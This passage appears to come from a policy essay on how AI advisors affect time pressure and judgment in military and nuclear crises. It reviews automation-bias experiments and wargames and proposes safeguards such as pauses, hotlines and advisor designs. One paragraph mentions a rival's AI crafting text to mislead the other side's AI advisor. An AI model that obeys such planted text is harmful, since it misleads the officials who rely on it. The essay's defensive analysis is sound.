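Armed forces have killed people by mistake in both ways. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, partly blame an established practice of relying on the automated settings. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress,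 according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

A decision aid can cause mistakes even if it improves decisions on average. *Automation*, an early experiment, compared how people handled the same events with and without an aid. Those with the aid did modestly better when it worked properly, but when it failed to alert them, they missed events because they were relying on it. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it fails and how much harm its failures do.

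### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds without a time limit, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

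In most rounds, people then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and the instructions described its source as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they got a recommendation. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale of AI background, so the estimate for the most knowledgeable is based on far fewer people. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since about half of the recommendations were correct.

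People switched their answers three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, whether the advice came from a person or from AI. But the harder rounds also gave people less time, hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase was due to time. Horowitz and Kahn did not set out to measure the effect of time, because they considered it established that time limits increase automation bias.

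In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide.

| Share of easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
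| Changed a right answer after wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Kept their answer after correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

About half of the advice was wrong, and cadets followed roughly 8% of the wrong recommendations and the public 18%. Kahn and colleagues classify the second row of the table as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

That conclusion looks doubtful. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. Kahn and colleagues base their percentages on 516. They therefore seem to have counted nearly every such round, including those in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. If so, actual distrust of the AI was much rarer than 44%.

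The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is better evidence. They were better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the public, but they still followed wrong advice less often after Kahn and colleagues controlled for this and for knowledge of AI. Military training may explain the difference, or West Point may attract people who are harder to sway. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public.

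Training that works for identifying aircraft may not help much with advice about a rival's intentions. A cadet could check an aircraft's wings and tail against a guide in seconds, but a president has no such guide to what China will do next.

Both aircraft studies also asked people for their own answer before showing them the advice, which probably made them more independent. In a crisis, leaders would often see the AI's assessment before forming a view. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people accepted 60% to 80% of automated recommendations even when these were demonstrably wrong. The gap between those rates and 8% or 18% suggests that the results depend heavily on the task.

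Brittain-Hale and Soldaat are more concerned about the effects over a career. They argue that commanders develop judgment by making decisions themselves, and that officers who keep deferring to a machine lose the practice they would need to overrule it. The survey of cadets can't test this because it took each of them only about 12 minutes.

Senior officers say that their trust in AI is conditional. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026), officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated AI systems in an imagined large war. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.68 when people shared control with the system and 0.59 when it was fully autonomous. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." The officers faced no deadline when they answered, and one who holds this view might still defer to the system with four minutes left to decide.

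### A launch warning in 1 minute 45 seconds

Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, describes an experiment that came closer to the decision a president would face. Tao put 113 people through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they saw 25 warning indicators, such as whether North Korean communications were normal or had suddenly gone quiet. They had 1 minute and 45 seconds, or about four seconds per indicator, to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first.

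Some people also saw what they believed was an AI's assessment of the same indicators. After each of the first four crises, everyone learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI's assessments matched the outcome every time for one group but were badly wrong once for another. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended striking first.

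| Group | Launched a nuclear strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI with a good record | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

These percentages fit 3 people out of 34, 11 out of 35 and 4 out of 44, so a few different decisions would have noticeably changed the result. The participants were 27 on average, and 68% reported no relevant expertise. Nobody received the same advice from a human expert, so Tao can't rule out that a general would have persuaded just as many.

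It is also debatable whether trusting the AI was a bias. People with no expertise and four seconds per indicator might reasonably think a system with a perfect record had read the data better than they did. But following it meant starting a nuclear war on a 67% estimate, even though all the evidence behind that estimate was on their own screens and looked calm.

The most useful result is that launches fell back to about the level without AI after the AI had failed once. Stanislav Petrov, who judged the Soviet alarm of 1983 to be false, had a similar reason for doubt because he knew his system was new. Tao suggests showing operators such failures in training. But the experiment had no final crisis in which the AI was right and the indicators were misleading, so participants who saw the failure may have learned to ignore the AI rather than judge it better.

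All participants had the same time limit, so the experiment doesn't show how a longer limit would have changed the results. Tao thinks real crises could produce more automation bias, because of greater stress and years of good experience with a system, or less, because people take more care when the stakes are high.

### Henry Kissinger at the table

These experiments tested individuals, but leaders usually decide in groups. Few people in a group may want to contradict an AI advisor, which one expert at the Taiwan workshop likened to Kissinger. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that the AI might effectively run the meeting even if a person remains in charge.

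A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose five ministers hear a bad recommendation and each has a 30% chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one objects is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

If the advisor's reputation cuts each minister's chance of objecting to 5%, this becomes

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

The group of five would then be less likely to challenge the advice than one independent minister. The numbers are invented, but they show why a little deference from each person can have a large effect on a group. Conformity could also lead the group to ignore a good advisor. If the most respected minister dismisses it in the first five minutes, the others may not mention it again.

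People may also defer to a machine because their orders require it. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes are the organisation's fault and need not involve any bias in the staff. They interpret the Israeli army's use of Lavender this way. Citing later reporting, they think early accounts that officers had only seconds for each target were probably wrong, and that the errors reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

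### When the rival has the AI

Leaders' beliefs about the other side's AI may also change how they behave. *Algorithmic Stability* describes a crisis game that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran in early 2023. The 29 players all had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, which had promised to defend a small ally, Orange State, against a nuclear rival, Purple State.

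CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. One had an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, and the other knew that Purple had AI but not how much or how Purple used it. Everything else was the same. The organisers had scripted Purple's moves, which became more violent over three rounds.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The groups' strategies did not differ significantly, and most players in both combined several kinds of response. Players who did not know about Purple's AI made more diplomatic contact because they wanted to deal with people directly. They were willing to slow down operations to do so. They also probed Purple more, choosing medium-strength responses 23 times, compared with 14 in the other group.

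By the third round, Purple had attacked Green's airfields, satellites and early-warning radars. The players who did not know about Purple's AI now hit back significantly harder, though without nuclear weapons, and argued that a strong blow might end the fighting. The informed players preferred limited strikes. Some of them discussed attacking the systems that supported Purple's decisions, to slow the crisis down and give people time to respond. Such an attack could easily go wrong, because a government whose AI advisor suddenly stopped working might assume that a much larger attack was coming.

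With about 15 people in each group, the game would more often than not have missed a difference as large as 30% against 60%, so the lack of a difference in the first round means little. The third-round result is also uncertain. CSIS compared the groups on about six measures, and even if knowledge of the rival's AI made no difference, six independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 26% of the time. The game's results are too weak to support CSIS's conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. The game also varied only the rival's AI, not the players' own advisor or how much time they had.

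In a larger simulation by Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University, almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals from the United States and Europe faced foreign interference in an election. Those who believed an AI program was directing the attack doubted their training, hesitated and asked for more intelligence, according to the VCU Wilder School. Those facing human hackers, with or without AI assistance, mostly followed their training.

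Unlike the others, a small group of the professionals, who believed that AI could eventually replace their profession entirely, acted rashly against the AI-directed attack. Experience and education made no difference to how people responded. If leaders react the same way, most would spend more of the decision window gathering information, but a few might act before they needed to.

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, surveyed American national security experts. In one experiment, the experts were more willing to retaliate for an accident by a rival's AI-enabled weapon than for a human error. In a second, they were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had.

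The second result suggests caution about AI rather than automation bias. That caution would help if the AI raised a false alarm but would be dangerous if the alarm were real. A government staffed by people like those in the experiments might respond slowly to warnings from its own AI but harshly to mistakes by its rival's AI. The experiments appeared just before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so experts who have since used such tools at work may trust them more.

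### Testing two advisors against the clock

None of these experiments gives both sides an AI advisor and also varies how long they have to decide. A test that did so would need two teams of real players, so that each side's moves could shorten the other's time to decide. Some pairs of teams would have advisors on both sides, some on one side and some on neither.

Researchers would need two kinds of game. In one, they would give teams a fixed time, such as 30 minutes or three hours, to see how a shortage of time affects their judgment. In the other, either team could act whenever it liked, to see whether having advisors makes people act sooner. Games with fixed times couldn't test this, because neither side could leave the other less time to decide by acting early.

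The teams would also need to be able to negotiate a settlement, since players who can only win or lose have less reason to wait. Researchers could use recordings to measure how long each team spent checking its advisor and how long it spent discussing the crisis. The advisor should have a known track record, and researchers should plant a few mistakes in its advice so that they could tell justified trust from automation bias. Training some teams with the advisor beforehand would show how much of the checking a government could do in peacetime.

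Such a test would need far more players than CSIS had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions of the game at the usual 5% level, researchers need roughly

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

games of each version, where *d* is the size of the difference in standard deviations. For a medium-sized difference of 0.5, this comes to 63 games of each version, or 126 in all. With five people on each team, that is 1,260 players just to compare advisors on both sides with no advisors at all. A difference twice as large would need only 32 games and 320 players.

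Using one person on each side would cut the larger sample from 1,260 people to 252, but researchers could not then observe whether a group defers to its advisor. Horowitz and Kahn recruited far more than 1,260 people for their survey, but it would be much harder to find that many who have worked in government and can spare an afternoon.

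## Ways to protect time for decision

Governments can try to protect deliberation time without waiting for the results of large experiments. Some possible measures are decades old. The measures differ in which loss of time they address and in how much a government risks by adopting them unilaterally.

### Forces that can wait

A government can remove the short deadline of launch on warning by planning to retaliate after an attack has landed, using forces that survive it. It would first rewrite its war plans so that none of them depended on launching vulnerable missiles before they were hit. Officers would then practise absorbing an attack and responding with the remaining forces. Command posts and radio links would also have to survive so that the president could send orders to surviving forces such as submarines.

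If a country waits for an attack to land before retaliating, it may lose some of its weapons, and how much that matters depends on its arsenal. Suppose a country has 400 warheads on missiles in silos and 1,000 on submarines, with 600 of those at sea at any time. If an attack destroys everything on land and in port, launching on warning lets the country retaliate with 1,000 warheads (the 400 in silos and the 600 at sea), while waiting leaves it 600. A rival that would be deterred by 1,000 warheads would very likely be deterred by 600 too. But a country with 50 silo missiles and no submarines might have nothing left to retaliate with, so it would need forces more likely to survive an attack before it could safely wait.

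The plan could also fail if submarines stop being safe. Two former US officials disagree about this in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, thinks the United States cannot count on hiding vessels hundreds of feet long, even over the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi, who oversaw arms control at the National Security Council, doesn't think submarines will become easy to detect soon, but says even a 10% increase in the risk to them might change how Washington deploys its forces.

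Vaddi can imagine countries agreeing, in calmer times, to leave each other's submarines alone. But he expects the United States to want to keep its ability to find enemy submarines, because its strategy includes threatening an enemy's nuclear forces.

Conventional war could also threaten nuclear forces. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that some American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks. A rival that attacked one to gain an edge in a conventional war might appear to be preparing a nuclear strike. Using separate satellites for the two jobs would reduce this danger, but it would be expensive.

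New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes nuclear-armed states as investing in deterrence instead of cooperation. A government can still give up launch on warning without a treaty, which would give its rival less reason to fear a launch over a false alarm.

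### A human decision on nuclear use

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement does not bind either government. Vaddi considers it a success that both governments used the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, but he would not call it an agreement.

The sentence is also narrower than the United States' own 2022 policy, which promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording covers the analysis a president receives as well as the final choice. McGuire thinks AI has to be present throughout nuclear command, especially in early warning, and that only the decision itself must stay with the president.

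On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work.

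A day earlier, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions (Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Perry World House found that governments had readily disavowed launches by algorithm but had not formally committed to renouncing them.

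A rule requiring human approval stops a government from meeting a short deadline by handing the decision to a machine. It does not lengthen the deadline, and a president can comply with it by approving an AI recommendation after 40 seconds.

The United States would give up little by adopting the rule unilaterally. McGuire argues that automating the launch decision would add a lot of risk and save a president only a few very stressful minutes. A government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders may see more value in automation. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system for this situation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that, by most accounts, Perimeter would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff.

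Perimeter could in principle have given Soviet leaders more time. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to fire on an ambiguous warning. Perimeter also left the launch to people, so it might satisfy the 2024 sentence. But a fault in such a system could give launch authority to the wrong people when nobody had attacked.

Cheating would be very hard to detect because countries closely guard how their forces use AI, and an inspector who saw a person at a console would still not know how much that person could change.

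### How markets slow down trading

Financial exchanges have more experience than governments with slowing down rapid interactions. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Because a halt applies to everyone, traders can use it to think without others trading ahead of them.

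China's stock market circuit breaker failed within days. The rule was to pause trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and close the exchanges after a 7% fall. On 7 January 2016, the market fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and its losses reached 7% almost immediately after the pause. Trading ended less than half an hour after it had begun, and regulators withdrew the rule that evening. A halt that people can foresee gives them a reason to act before it starts, and many traders had apparently sold early because they feared they would be unable to sell later.

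*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, proposed a way to remove the reward for being slightly faster. Exchanges normally process orders one at a time as they arrive. When the price of S&P 500 futures rises in Chicago, a fund in New York that tracks the same index is briefly too cheap, and whoever gets an order there first makes the profit. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. As traders got faster, the typical opportunity went from lasting 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit on each barely changed.

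Under their proposal, an exchange would collect orders for a fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. Arriving early within the interval would bring no advantage. Being faster would matter only when news came so late that the fast trader could still react before the auction and the slow one couldn't. If the fast trader is ahead by a time *δ* and the interval is *τ*, the share of news for which this happens is

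*δ* / *τ*

A lead of one millisecond is 1% of a 100-millisecond interval. Even with that lead, several equally fast traders would have to outbid one another, which would use up most of the profit.

### A pause that both governments keep

A crisis version would address deadlines that a rival sets. Two governments could agree to make certain moves, such as sending more ships or announcing sanctions, only at noon each day. If one side works an hour faster, its speed would help with only 1/24 of new developments, or about 4%, according to the formula. If only one side has an AI advisor and it is 36 hours faster, a daily interval is too short to help, and a weekly one would still leave that side an advantage about 21% of the time. Fixed intervals therefore suit rivals whose advisors are about equally fast.

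The two sides would need an automatic halt for exchanges at machine speed. They might agree that after ten rounds of jamming, both systems stop until an official on each side restarts them. The agreement would have to exempt defence against incoming missiles, because no ship's crew would accept being unable to shoot one down.

A government can set up its own safeguards without an agreement with its rival. White wants commanders to be "architects of restraint" who set confidence thresholds, stress-test the algorithms and install automatic circuit breakers before any fighting starts. A halt by one side may end the exchange if the rival's systems only respond to the other side's actions, but if they are programmed to press an advantage, the side that halts could lose ships while it waits.

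An exchange can reject an order that comes too early, but nobody can reject an early missile. Each government would therefore need to detect a violation soon enough to respond. The waiting game gives a rough idea of how good detection has to be. In that game, waiting together was worth 4 to each side and rushing together was worth 1. Suppose a government that breaks the pause gets *f* if it succeeds, but only 1 if its rival notices in time, which happens with probability *c*. If the rival is keeping the pause, keeping it too is better when *f*(1 − *c*) + *c* < 4, or

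*c* > (*f* − 4) / (*f* − 1)

Without any chance of detection, a government would cheat on a pause whether a successful surprise is worth 4.5 or 7. A 1-in-7 chance of detection is enough to deter cheating when the surprise is worth 4.5, but the chance must be above 50% when it is worth 7. A fairly modest ability to watch each other could therefore make a pause worth keeping, provided each side also trusts the other to keep it at the start.

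A pause would have to cover mostly large movements that satellites can detect, such as ships leaving port or aircraft moving to new bases. Satellites cannot detect a programmer placing malicious code in a power grid or an officer giving a drone new instructions. Even visible movements would lead to false accusations, as when a patrol boat strays off course, so the two sides would need a way to ask each other about apparent violations.

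A government could also abuse the timing. If both sides know that a pause begins at noon, each may spend the morning racing to position its forces, as traders in Shanghai rushed to sell. Letting either side start a pause immediately would prevent that race, but a government could then seize an island and call for a pause an hour later.

### Lines between governments

Direct contact can reduce the time spent checking, because a government that wants to know whether a move was deliberate can ask the other side. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a new channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They were to sign the memorandum "as soon as possible" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, 2026).

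By mid-November, talks on the memorandum were moving slowly because of divisions within the US administration, according to *The US and China Are Preparing a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents* (Tserkovny, 2026), a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting. Lower-level contacts continued, and officers from both sides met in Washington on 2–3 November and discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly (*U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, Newsroom America, 2026). Later that month, they met in Shanghai to review the rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft (*China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement*, China Military Online, 2026).

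The AI incident channel was still mostly an intention. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders will get "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can define thresholds and authorise a response.

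Even when a line works, someone must be willing to answer it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first crisis. That seems right, because an official who already knows the person at the other end can spend less time working out what a message means.

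Michael Horowitz suggests that governments build on the naval talks by signing an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. They would share information about the machine-learning military systems they deploy. If one side's drone then behaved strangely, the other side would know a little more about whether a person had ordered it to. Neither side would have to reveal its algorithms, but each would probably hold back information about its best systems, the ones that might matter most in a crisis.

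New technology will not necessarily make such an agreement obsolete within months. Perry World House argues that this depends on how fast armed forces can adopt AI, and that they adopt it slowly. The Pentagon's adoption of commercial models in 2026 suggests that armed forces may adopt software faster than that, but the argument probably still holds for ships and missiles.

Faster contact could also add pressure to reply quickly. The 1963 hotline set no time limit for replies, but a government that has come to expect answers in ten minutes may read an hour's silence as hostility. An automatic receipt could state when a reply will come, such as six o'clock that evening, so that silence until then would be less likely to seem hostile. However, a government could use those hours to prepare an attack, and missing its own deadline would look worse than never having set one.

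### Advisors that exchange proposals

AI advisors could also help two governments look for a settlement. Each advisor would draft possible terms, and an official would approve a draft before it went to the other side. The other government's advisor would translate the draft, compare it with earlier proposals and estimate its consequences. That government's leaders would then accept, reject or amend it. In 1962 Robert Kennedy and Sorensen took 45 minutes to draft one reply, and an AI advisor could give leaders a dozen drafts in that time.

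A dozen draft proposals would confuse leaders more than the two Soviet letters confused the ExComm during the Cuban missile crisis. Each side could limit itself to one approved proposal per interval, with each new proposal replacing its last. Fixing the length of the intervals, as Budish and his colleagues proposed for financial trading, would also give both sides the same time to think.

The exchange could give away secrets, because a rival's advisor might send hundreds of slightly different proposals to find out exactly where a government stops refusing. Limiting the number of messages helps prevent this. The rival's advisor might also write text designed to mislead the other side's AI in ways an official wouldn't notice. To guard against that, officials would have to read the original proposal themselves, which uses up some of the time saved.

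A more ambitious design would keep rejected offers private. Each government would give a sealed list of deals it could accept to a system that both had inspected, and the system would reveal only those on both lists. If Kennedy and Khrushchev had each listed a withdrawal from Cuba in return for a no-invasion pledge and the quiet removal of missiles from Turkey, both would have learned that a deal existed without either having to propose it. However, each side has a reason to leave off terms it would accept only reluctantly, hoping for better ones. If both did so, the system would find no overlap, and the governments might wrongly conclude that war was the only option left.

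### What the advisor should show

A government can improve its own advisor without asking anyone else. Suppose a rival fleet will reach a disputed island in 60 hours. An advisor could present the options like this:

| Option | Latest time to order it | Can leaders undo it? | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send ships towards the island | Hour 20 | Yes | Nothing |
| Make a private offer | Hour 50 | Partly | Nothing |
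| Blockade, if ships are already there | Hour 54 | Yes | A surprise attack |
| Air strike on the fleet | Hour 58 | No | A blockade, and probably a settlement |

The table shows leaders that they have 20 hours before they must decide anything, and that sending ships keeps the blockade available until hour 54. An advisor that only recommended the best plan might propose an air strike in the first hour, and the leaders might not realise that they could wait another 57 hours. But the rival will see the ships leave and may cut its own deliberation short.

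The expiry times are estimates, and staff may shorten them without meaning to. If three offices each take 10% off as a safety margin, an expiry time of hour 54 becomes about hour 39 (54 × 0.9³). An advisor should therefore show the original estimate with its range, so leaders can choose the margin themselves.

Hurried people often don't get far down a list, so an AI advisor that lists reversible steps first makes leaders more likely to consider them. This ordering steers leaders, so they should know about it and agree to it beforehand. A rival that learned of it might count on a mild first response. The ordering would also be wrong for some decisions, such as whether to shoot down an incoming missile.

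Showing how uncertain an AI advisor's recommendation is could reduce the time people spend checking it. Since AI models often change their answers when someone repeats a question, the advisor could answer each question several times and report how often its recommendation changed. Shanahan also wants US leaders to require explicit disclosure when generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. Without disclosure, a president might ask for a second opinion and not know that it came from the same model.

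Rehearsals would let leaders learn how the advisor fails. Staff could plant errors in its advice, as in Tao's experiment, and include cases where the advisor is right and the other indicators are misleading, so that leaders don't simply learn to ignore it. Leaders could also state their own view before seeing the AI's advice. This would take perhaps a few half-days a year, though even that might be hard to fit into a president's schedule.

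### Would a slower side lose?

Military officers have a serious objection to most of these measures. If a government binds itself to wait a day before responding, its rival knows it has a day to act. If the rival can seize an island in 20 hours, its troops will have dug in before a 24-hour pause ends. Even a government that only insists on careful checking may end up reacting to the other side's moves, as Japan and the United States did in RAND's wargame.

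Whether the objection holds depends on how much a side gains by moving first. If seizing the island takes ten days, a one-day pause leaves nine days to respond. Retaliation for a nuclear attack will be about as strong a day later if it comes from submarines that the rival can't find. Governments could therefore set different speeds for different decisions. Ships could shoot down missiles automatically, commanders could have an hour to move aircraft out of danger, and leaders could take days to decide whether to strike fixed targets on a rival's territory.

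Those limits depend on estimates of the first-move advantage, and the estimates can be badly wrong. In 1914, leaders increasingly believed that a quick blow could be decisive, but no army could deliver one. Armed forces that train to strike first may make the same mistake, so a government should ask people outside those units to check the units' estimates.

A government can also spend money to reduce the advantage of moving first. Mines and anti-ship missiles on a threatened island would slow a landing and give the government more days to decide. A rival can see at least some of these defences, unlike a president's intention to wait. But they can take years to buy and install, so a government that has neglected them could do little to catch up once a crisis begins.
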